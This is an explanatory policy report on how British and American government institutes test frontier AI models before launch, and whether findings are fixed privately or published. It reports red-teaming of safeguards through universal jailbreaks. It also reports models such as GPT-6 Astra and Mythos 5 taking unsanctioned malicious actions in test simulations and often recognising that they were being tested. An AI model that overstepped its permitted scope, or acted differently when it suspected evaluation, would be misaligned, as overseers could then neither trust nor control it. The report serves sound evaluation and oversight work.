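# Private Remediation and Public Disclosure in Government Testing of AI Models Before Launch

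## What is government testing before launch, and who sees the results?

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before the developer releases it. Two government institutes do this work, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They test the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They depend on the developers' consent because neither institute has legal authority over a launch.

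A finding is anything a tester establishes about a model. Some findings concern flaws that the developer can fix, and others concern abilities that the model will still have at launch. An institute can use private remediation, which means reporting a finding only to the developer so that the developer deals with it before launch. It can also use public disclosure, which means publishing the finding and naming the model. Both institutes have done some of each, and people who follow their work disagree about which does more good.

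### The two institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a paper on its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing safety research, and exchanging information with groups including companies, policymakers and the public. It added that it was not a regulator and that developers remained responsible for their release decisions. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute now describes its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, and reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

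The American body also dates from November 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the new mandate covered voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of American and adversary systems. It was renamed again in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for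 Super Intelligence. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is otherwise almost the same as in 2025.

CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year government loan. On that basis, UK AISI has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed one in April 2026 after four days, his successor resigned within months, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent director.

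Both institutes get access to models through voluntary agreements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the Bletchley summit to give the British institute their latest models ahead of release. By May 2024 the institute had tested one frontier model before the model's launch, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The American institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes them as a framework for access before and after public release. One stated aim was for British and American testers to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*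 (2024).

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, so five large American developers had agreed to testing. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that six days later the Commerce Department's own announcement was no longer on its website.

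### One test from access to launch

The British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The test is a useful case because both governments published an account of it, and UK AISI described its general procedure that same month in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The developer's launch date determines the testing schedule, so the British testers do much of their work before the model arrives. They design their experiments, have them reviewed, and draft the structure of the report. They also give each company and each exercise a code name, and share information only with the staff who need it.

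Then the developer grants access, ideally to more than one version of the model. Testers want the version that the public will get, with its safeguards in place (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help). They also want a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still be capable of explaining it, and testers cannot measure that capability if they see only the refusal. The AI Security Institute also asks to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk to the company's own evaluators. American practice looks similar on this point, as NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

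The testing combines quick methods with slower, more labor-intensive ones. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes asked the model written questions, gave it software tools and multi-step tasks to complete, had scientists watch it work, and had specialists attack its safeguards. UK AISI's 2024 pilot scheme arranged such methods in tiers. An automated first pass takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. If that finds something worrying, the institute moves to tests with more manual work, which take another week or two, and in serious cases to expert attacks and studies with human participants that can last several weeks. The institute called these tiers an ideal that it had yet to reach. If a company hands over its model two weeks before launch, there is no time for the top tier, so UK AISI was considering doing most of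 its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one for release.

The testers then report their findings to the developer. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the public release. The company then decides whether to strengthen a filter, retrain the model, limit who may use it, postpone the launch, or do nothing. A retest would show whether a change worked, but it requires a revised model and a few spare days. The institutes' published overview describes what they found but does not say whether Anthropic changed anything in response, or whether they tested again.

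### What testers find, and what a developer can repair

The easiest finding to act on is an ordinary software vulnerability in the system around the model, for instance in the code that connects a chatbot to a user's files. Engineers can locate the fault, fix it and check that the attack no longer works.

Weak safeguards are harder to fix. A developer can block a given jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, but others usually remain. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, the American team used jailbreaks that were already public, and most of them worked. The British team added private ones of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release of December 2025, states that every system the institute had tested was still open to some form of bypass.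 It also reports that, between model generations, the time UK AISI's specialists needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, a general way round a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase. That figure does not separate the effect of the institute's reports from that of the developers' own work, but it indicates that repairing a safeguard makes a bypass take longer to find without ruling it out.

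Capability findings measure what a model can do, and they are mostly not defects to repair. In the joint test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. Later models have gone much further. The AI Security Institute reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyber-attacks from start to finish. The same skill helps defenders find holes in a network before criminals do, so removing it would remove part of what customers pay for. The developer can instead restrict access or watch for misuse, but only with a closed model, which runs on servers the developer controls or licenses. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the released copies.

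The remaining kind is unwanted behaviour, which is what a model does without anyone asking for it. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Further training may make such behaviour rarer, and monitoring may catch it. It is doubtful that a developer can remove it while its causes are unclear, as they often are. In October, for example, the institute was still working out why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during one of the institute's tests.

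So the developer is the right party to tell about a software flaw, and clearly the first to tell about a jailbreak. When testers find a capability, the developer is one of several parties that might need to act.

### Who receives a finding

After the developer, other parts of government are usually the next to see the results. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies may take part in a test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Agencies were already taking part in 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lent experts for the cyber work, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security lent experts for the biology. British findings go to national security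 partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

A finding may also appear in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at launch. The developer decides what goes in. OpenAI noted in its card for o1 that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Developers have since disclosed more, at least about the British results. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI.

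The public sees what an institute itself chooses to publish. In 2024 that included two fairly full joint reports on named American models. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after the launch and covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards. The report on o1 appeared 13 days after its launch and covered the same subjects except safeguards. It found that o1 solved 45 per cent of the 40 public cyber challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The extra successes included three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. But the British institute withheld its biology results both times, in keeping with its February 2024 statement that it would publish "a select portion" of its evaluations.

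The US government has published few reports on its evaluations since then. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Around June 2026, NIST's list of the centre's news and publications showed four reports on named models: the two joint reports of 2024, one on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The list may be incomplete, but the only reports it shows on American models are the two from 2024, before the centre became CAISI. If those two count towards the 40, at most one evaluation in twenty led to a public report on an American model. The share of models could be higher, since a single model may go through several evaluations, but CAISI has given no breakdown. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.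 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for a reversal that same month (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

UK AISI, by contrast, has published more evaluations that name the model, though it started with few. In early 2026 Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, both of them the joint reports mentioned above, and 22 models whose results the institute had reported without naming them. The count omits a November 2025 post on the behaviour of three named Claude models. During 2026 the institute published separate evaluations of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

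### Two views of what the testing is for

The case for private remediation is that a finding prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and before launch only the developer can change the model. A single fix then protects every user, including the great majority who will never read an evaluation. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in December 2025 that the government tests systems with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. NIST likewise lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things its agreements support. That voluntary basis matters to the argument because a company that expects embarrassment can hand over its model later, provide fewer versions and less help from its engineers, or stop handing it over. On this view, access depends on keeping the results from the public, though officials with a need to know still get them.

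Supporters of public disclosure can also quote the institutes. In 2024, the AI Security Institute listed the benefits of outside testing, starting with independent verification of companies' claims about their models, which it linked to public confidence. If only the company and a few officials can see the result, nobody else has a reason for confidence. A developer also cannot repair a capability, so other people must prepare for it, such as those who defend hospital networks or write the law. These people are mostly outside the company and often outside the executive branch. The Associated Press compares this testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and share the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because a published jailbreak helps attackers, whereas a crash rating does not help anyone cause a crash. It fits capability scores better, since a score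 can warn people without giving them a method.

Neither institute has ever described itself as serving only one of these purposes. The British press release of December 2025 praises both the fixing of vulnerabilities before wide use and the value of public evidence for decision makers. The two aims conflict only when people outside the company could use a finding that the company would prefer to keep quiet. Does testing help mainly through what the developer changes, or through what everyone else decides once they know the results? Can an institute inform the public without losing the access that produced the finding?

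## How does a private report get a flaw fixed before launch?

If testing helps mainly through what the developer changes, several steps must succeed in order. The tester must find a flaw that the developer missed and report it in time for the developer to change the model or the software around it. The developer must then make a change that works. If they do, people who use the product after launch never encounter the flaw.

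If a retest before launch shows that a fix has failed, the developer can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Users then avoid the flaw about 41 per cent of the time. If a retest catches every failed fix, and a second attempt also works 80 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 49 per cent. So even with able testers and willing developers, about half of the flaws could still reach users. A report also adds little if the developer's own staff would have found the flaw a week later.

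### The ChatGPT Agent case

OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes the best-documented example, which concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on the user's behalf. CAISI received early access to the product, which helped its team understand the system's architecture. The team later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

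CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product would block any attack. After further analysis, its team, which included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, found a way past those protections. Their demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

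This case is good evidence for much of the causal argument. OpenAI had released a product with a serious flaw, an outside team found it, and the report went straight to the engineers who could repair it. Persistence also mattered, because OpenAI might have received a report of two harmless bugs, or no report at all, if the team had stopped at its first assessment.

This case is weaker evidence for testing before launch because the flaws were found in a product people were already using, although early access had given the team useful knowledge. OpenAI does not state how long users were exposed, or whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix. The flaws were also partly conventional software vulnerabilities, which are the easiest kind of flaw to fix.

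### Repeated rounds of testing and repair

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. Its team looked for universal jailbreaks in prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the team tested them again. The two sides met about once a week. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI describes it as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch.

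UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during this period. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its usage policies. OpenAI also further trained some of its classifiers, the automated filters for harmful content. It used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved, and fixed configuration faults that had let harmful material through unchecked.

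OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix the flaws in these reports, or how many of the reports led to a change. It gives better evidence of retesting, since the testers attacked the system again after each round of repairs. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the full moderation system was substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still beat it, but universal attacks now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who raised that many flags would probably lose their account.

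Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. Both institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the overall design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them to address that whole class of attacks. Early notice probably matters most for a change like that, which a company can hardly make in the last week before a launch.

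The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when the post appeared. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it received or how long the fixes took. It says it kept giving the institutes its latest systems as it improved them, so they could test later versions, but it doesn't report a retest of any particular fix.

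Both accounts come from the companies that made the repairs. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed the posts on the day they appeared and referred its readers to them. NIST also wrote of "concrete security improvements" and pointed to the same two posts. The institutes endorsed the companies' accounts in these statements but did not supply independent ones. Selection is a problem because a company decides which cases to describe and has little reason to write about a report it ignored. Outright self-flattery seems less of a worry, since OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had released a product in which a skilled attacker could sometimes take over a user's session.

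### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyber-attacks close to its launch. Its experts needed six hours of work to find a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that the model carried out over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

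The Decoder's report on UK AISI's own evaluation of the model describes the same gap. This case is more reliable than the 2025 cases because the tester and the developer have both publicly reported it.

UK AISI found a serious weakness and OpenAI responded, but no outsider could confirm that the response had worked. OpenAI had better evidence about attacks by outside experts it had hired to test the cyber safeguards. It reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns, but it reports no such result in its passage on UK AISI's jailbreak. Building that attack had taken six hours, so repeating it on a working version would probably have taken less time. OpenAI does not explain why it launched the model without that check.

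### What government testers add

Outsiders other than governments also report flaws privately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak testing by four private organisations, which could see where in the safeguards their attempts failed. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, and it added mitigations for them. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Safeguards can evidently improve a great deal without a government report, so the case for government testers has to rest on what they find that others would not.

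Anthropic says governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. It says public bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays people who report flaws, bring in many varied reports, but specialist teams are more likely to find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge. The ChatGPT Agent case fits this description because CAISI's team needed two kinds of expertise to see that the flaws were dangerous.

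Governments also hold knowledge that companies cannot lawfully obtain. For example, a developer cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic has worked on this problem with national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Anthropic says the partnership combines the government's subject expertise with the industry's technical skill. The partners built a classifier to guard against nuclear misuse, which Anthropic has deployed on conversations with Claude. Building a safeguard together is different from a tester reporting a flaw, but it shows how official knowledge can improve a commercial product.

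It is unclear how much classified knowledge the institutes use in their own tests. Neither of the September 2025 posts mentions any, and CAISI's 2025 mandate referred to unclassified evaluations. Experts on loan from an intelligence agency, like those who took part in the test of OpenAI's o1, may still know which attacks are worth trying but not be allowed to explain why. This advantage is plausible, but the published cases do not demonstrate it.

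The institutes also get their budgets from the state, while a private testing firm may want the developer's business again next year. This financial independence should make it easier for the institutes to deliver bad news, even if only the developer hears it. OpenAI cites the value of partners with the "resources and incentives" to test rigorously.

### Why a developer may share more in private

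The testers in these cases had far more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models, and internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, and switched off particular protections so that testers could examine others separately. Anthropic shared details of how its safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its classifiers' scores for each attempt.

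This kind of access saves time because testers can see why an attack failed and improve it, and can start with the design's likely weak points. The same material would be just as useful to a criminal. OpenAI says its public summary of Astra's safeguards leaves out details that could help attackers. Rival companies might also learn from the designs, and a list of known vulnerabilities could embarrass the developer. A developer that expected publication would therefore have reason to share less with testers.

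Neither company says it required confidentiality in exchange for access. Both later published an outline of what the testers had found, so they evidently did not think every finding had to stay secret permanently. Their conduct supports keeping technical details private and keeping a flaw private until the developer has fixed it, but it gives less support to staying silent about the flaw after that.

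Deep access also makes the benefit of private reports harder to measure. OpenAI notes that malicious users without UK AISI's access and expertise would have found some of the failures much harder to reach. Fixing those failures still adds a margin of safety, because attackers improve and designs leak, but the number of private reports does not directly show how many attacks were prevented.

### Findings that no patch removes

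Private reports work best when there is something to repair. The evaluation of GPT-5.5 also produced a capability finding, from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small business networks with weak security if someone had already gained entry. CAISI's experts probed the same model by hand and saw a marginal increase in capability over GPT-5.3-Codex.

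OpenAI had no flaw to patch here, so it controlled who could use the skill. It added restrictions on searching for software vulnerabilities at scale and on combining several into one attack. It reserved such help for users in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies their identity and purpose. OpenAI writes that capability testing informed these choices but does not single out the institutes' results.

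A private report of a capability can therefore still help if it makes the developer more careful about access. But limits on access depend on the safeguards that enforce them, and UK AISI had found a general way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. Both the model's skill and the weakly defended networks remained after launch.

Another difficulty is that unwanted behaviour seen in a test may not occur in real use. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. With no instruction on whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When UK AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. No real system was at risk. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so UK AISI was unsure how far the results apply to real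 settings and was running further experiments to find out.

The system card's section on this evaluation describes no change to the model in response. Astra launched with a monitoring system that can pause or end a conversation when it detects potentially serious misbehaviour, but OpenAI attributes that system to its experience of using Astra internally, so it does not count as a fix prompted by UK AISI's report.

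The experiment suggests that clearer instructions would partly fix the flaw. OpenAI can write some of the model's instructions, but customers write many of them. A report that went only to OpenAI would help those customers only if OpenAI passed the lesson on. OpenAI did so here by publishing the results in the system card.

### Short deadlines and no duty to act

A tester with too little time can miss a flaw, or produce a reassuring result that deserves little trust. In the clearest recent example, Apollo Research, a private tester that studies deception and sabotage by AI models, had three days to examine Astra before its launch. It saw low rates of misbehaviour, but warned that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, because the testing period had been short and Astra had often shown signs of recognising that it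 was in a test.

The strongest results came from longer relationships. UK AISI's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards came from several months of work, and Anthropic's testers had access to its systems at various stages of development. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can go deeper than a single evaluation before launch. This supports private remediation in general, but it weakens the idea that the last weeks before a release are the best time for it. Much of the useful work could happen months earlier, on prototypes, or after release, on products already in use.

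Under the voluntary agreements, the developer has no duty to act on a report, even a timely one. A company that learns of a flaw three days before a release decides alone whether the flaw justifies a delay. If the report stays private, no customer or legislator can ask what the company did about the flaw.

Supporters of private remediation can reply that developers have their own reasons to act. If criminals had exploited the ChatGPT Agent flaws, OpenAI would have faced angry customers and a damaged reputation, so it had a strong incentive to make a repair that took its engineers at most one business day. The incentive is weaker when a repair would delay a major product, or when the harm would fall on people who are not customers, such as the patients of a hospital that somebody attacks with the model's help. The published cases provide little evidence of how developers behave in these situations,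 because most involve a developer that did act. The public would not learn of a report that a company ignored unless the company or the tester revealed it.

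## How often do developers act on what outside testers find?

The public rarely learns what a company did about a private report. Published findings are easier to follow up because anyone can search for a later company statement describing a fix. Four researchers did this for 179 serious published findings and found a documented response to 25, about one in seven. Developers probably act more often than that, but no public source establishes how much more often.

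### The Belfer Center study

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* appeared on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

Many findings need no response, such as a finding that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, so the researchers narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. Each had to rest on empirical evidence, concern a model or developer that a reader could identify, and describe a possible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own public safety frameworks, where companies describe the dangers they watch for and the precautions they promise. This was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss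 a danger that appears in its own framework.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, the mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no qualifying mitigation for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0 per cent).

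The researchers also checked whether policymakers had taken up any of the 211 published adverse findings. They documented uptake for 40 of them, or 19 per cent, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Whether a mitigation is proportionate is a matter of judgement, and another team might have accepted more responses. But even if the researchers wrongly rejected 20, correcting that would raise the share from 14 per cent to only 25 per cent. Late findings may also have distorted the figure. A company that learned of a problem in August 2026 had at most about three months to fix it and publish an account before the study appeared.

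The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. They do not claim that companies ignored 86 per cent of the findings.

### An undocumented response and no response

A finding could be among the 154 because the company fixed the problem without telling anyone, announced the fix without mentioning the tester, made a change that the researchers considered too small, or retired the model. The company may also have read the report and done nothing, or never read it.

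The study's definition can easily exclude a real response. For example, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5's cyber help but did not explicitly credit the institutes' results. A strict reading would therefore probably not count the restrictions as a response to UK AISI's evaluation, even though users would have encountered them.

The 25 documented cases are therefore a minimum, because companies may have acted on some of the other 154 findings without documenting it. If they did so for a quarter of them, the overall response rate would be about 35 per cent; for half, 57 per cent. A rate of 80 per cent would require undocumented action on about 118 of the 154. That seems high for a group that includes academic papers as well as government evaluations, but nothing in the public record rules it out.

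Companies may have solved the problem in fewer than these 25 cases, because a new safeguard can be documented and still turn out not to work. UK AISI, for example, could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests. A documented mitigation is evidence that a company reached the second stage, but only a retest can show whether the mitigation worked.

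Companies have some respectable reasons not to document their response to a finding. A precise description of a repair may help an attacker guess what the company left unrepaired. Several teams may also have found the same weakness, so crediting only one would be misleading. One less respectable reason is reluctance to admit that an outsider found something the company's own staff missed.

System cards are the obvious place for developers to record how they responded to outside testers, but most of the evaluations reported there are internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68 per cent of them as internal. That leaves roughly two per card from anyone else, and developers fund some of the outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety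 claims are accurate. If a system card doesn't mention a response, that is therefore weak evidence that the developer did nothing. Transformer found that recent cards listed vulnerabilities from UK AISI but none from CAISI, but CAISI may have found little or the developers may not have credited it.

Not acting on a finding can also be defensible. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative about other settings. A developer might reasonably conclude that a behaviour seen in an artificial exercise will not occur in its product. Unless the developer gives its reasons, outsiders cannot assess that decision or distinguish it from neglect.

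### Why the figures do not measure private reporting

All 449 reports in the study were public, so the 14 per cent figure does not measure how often developers fix flaws reported to them privately. CAISI, for example, privately reported flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed them and credited CAISI by name, which is the kind of response the researchers were looking for. But the public learned the details from OpenAI, so a study that starts from testers' published reports could easily miss the case.

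Most of the institutes' work falls into the same gap. UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, but it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Many of its published results did not name the models. The study would exclude those results because it requires an identifiable model or developer, without which nobody can check what a company did about a flaw.

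Developers may well respond to private reports from an institute more often than to published findings in general. An institute's testers may work closely with a company's engineers, whereas an academic may publish a paper about a model without speaking to the company that made it. Published findings may also overrepresent failures, if testers have less reason to write about flaws that were fixed quickly. On the other hand, developers may have less reason to act on a private report, because ignoring it brings no questions from customers or journalists.

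Contracts can also affect which findings become public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines reviews in which outside assessors work inside a developer, and warns about exit clauses. Such a clause may encourage a company to take part, but it also lets the company withhold adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place. If the withheld findings are the ones a developer least wanted to act on, the published findings make developers look more responsive than they are.

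These biases point in different directions, and there is no good way to estimate their sizes. We therefore can't infer from the study that private reports fail six times out of seven, or from the success of the best-known cases that they usually work.

### UK AISI's evidence that safeguards have improved

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the main official evidence that some safeguards have become much stronger, which one might not expect if developers were ignoring most of what testers told them. The institute's red-teamers, specialists who pose as attackers, recorded how much time and effort they needed to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They did this for each of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025.

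An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required the team to develop a new attack. This is the increase of about 40 times that UK AISI reports. Both attacks worked about equally well once the testers had them, so the improvement was in the effort needed to break the safeguards. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It also cautions that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

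The comparison covers only two systems, which UK AISI does not name. The UK government described the change as one "between model generations", which suggests an older and a newer version of the same product, but the Trends Report describes them only as two leading systems, which could have come from different companies. This matters because companies differ widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies reported that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If the two systems came from different developers, a tenfold difference between companies could account for much of the 40-fold rise, leaving perhaps a fourfold improvement over time.

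The gains are also narrow. Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. According to the AISI report, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The report also describes more limited progress on open-weight models, whose users can remove trained refusals and turn off monitoring.

Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the experts. Testers who learn from each attack should get faster, which would hide some of the improvement in safeguards. Testers who can see a filter's internal scores should also finish sooner than outsiders. A more reliable measure would change only the safeguards and keep the same team, access and requests.

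UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, but it does not appear to have published a second one in the first half of 2026. The closest thing to an update is its test of GPT-5.5, in which finding a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards took six hours. Davies had given a figure of 10 minutes for requests outside biology, so the longer time suggests that at least one developer had extended strong protection to another field. The comparison is rough because the models and requests were different.

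A less encouraging result came in February 2026, when the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours people need to break a safeguard is a poor measure of its strength once software does the searching, because an attack may take a lot of computing but very little expert time.

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but this does not show that developers fail to act on its reports. A company could fix every vulnerability the institute reported, and the testers could still find a new one in the next version. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks.

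### How much of the improvement comes from private reports?

The AISI report credits the progress to companies training models to refuse more reliably, adding systems that monitor conversations in real time, and putting more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Private reports contribute most directly to the work on jailbreaks, and they can also influence the other measures. Anthropic, for example, restructured its classifiers after the institutes exposed a weakness in the design. But companies also employ their own testers, hire private firms and pay members of the public for jailbreaks.

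Gains in models' intelligence and ability to recognise harmful requests seem to explain little of the improvement in safeguards. UK AISI checked this using data from a public competition in which people attacked a range of models, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies concluded that effort and investment by the companies had driven the improvement. This makes it plausible that outside reports helped, since companies can use them to decide where to direct their effort, but it does not separate the reports' contribution from that of the companies' own work.

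The starting point of the 40-fold comparison also complicates the case for private reporting. Testers broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, so its developer could have learned of the weakness and repaired it without a private report from government. Blocking that attack might by itself have increased the time testers needed from minutes to hours, because they would then have had to invent a new one.

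A simple comparison between companies also would not show whether testers' reports lead developers to strengthen their safeguards. UK AISI has worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, which both companies were already investing heavily in, so their safeguards might be stronger than other companies' even if the institute's reports had made no difference. A fairer test would compare similar safeguards at companies with similar budgets, only some of which had received reports, but there are probably too few leading developers for that.

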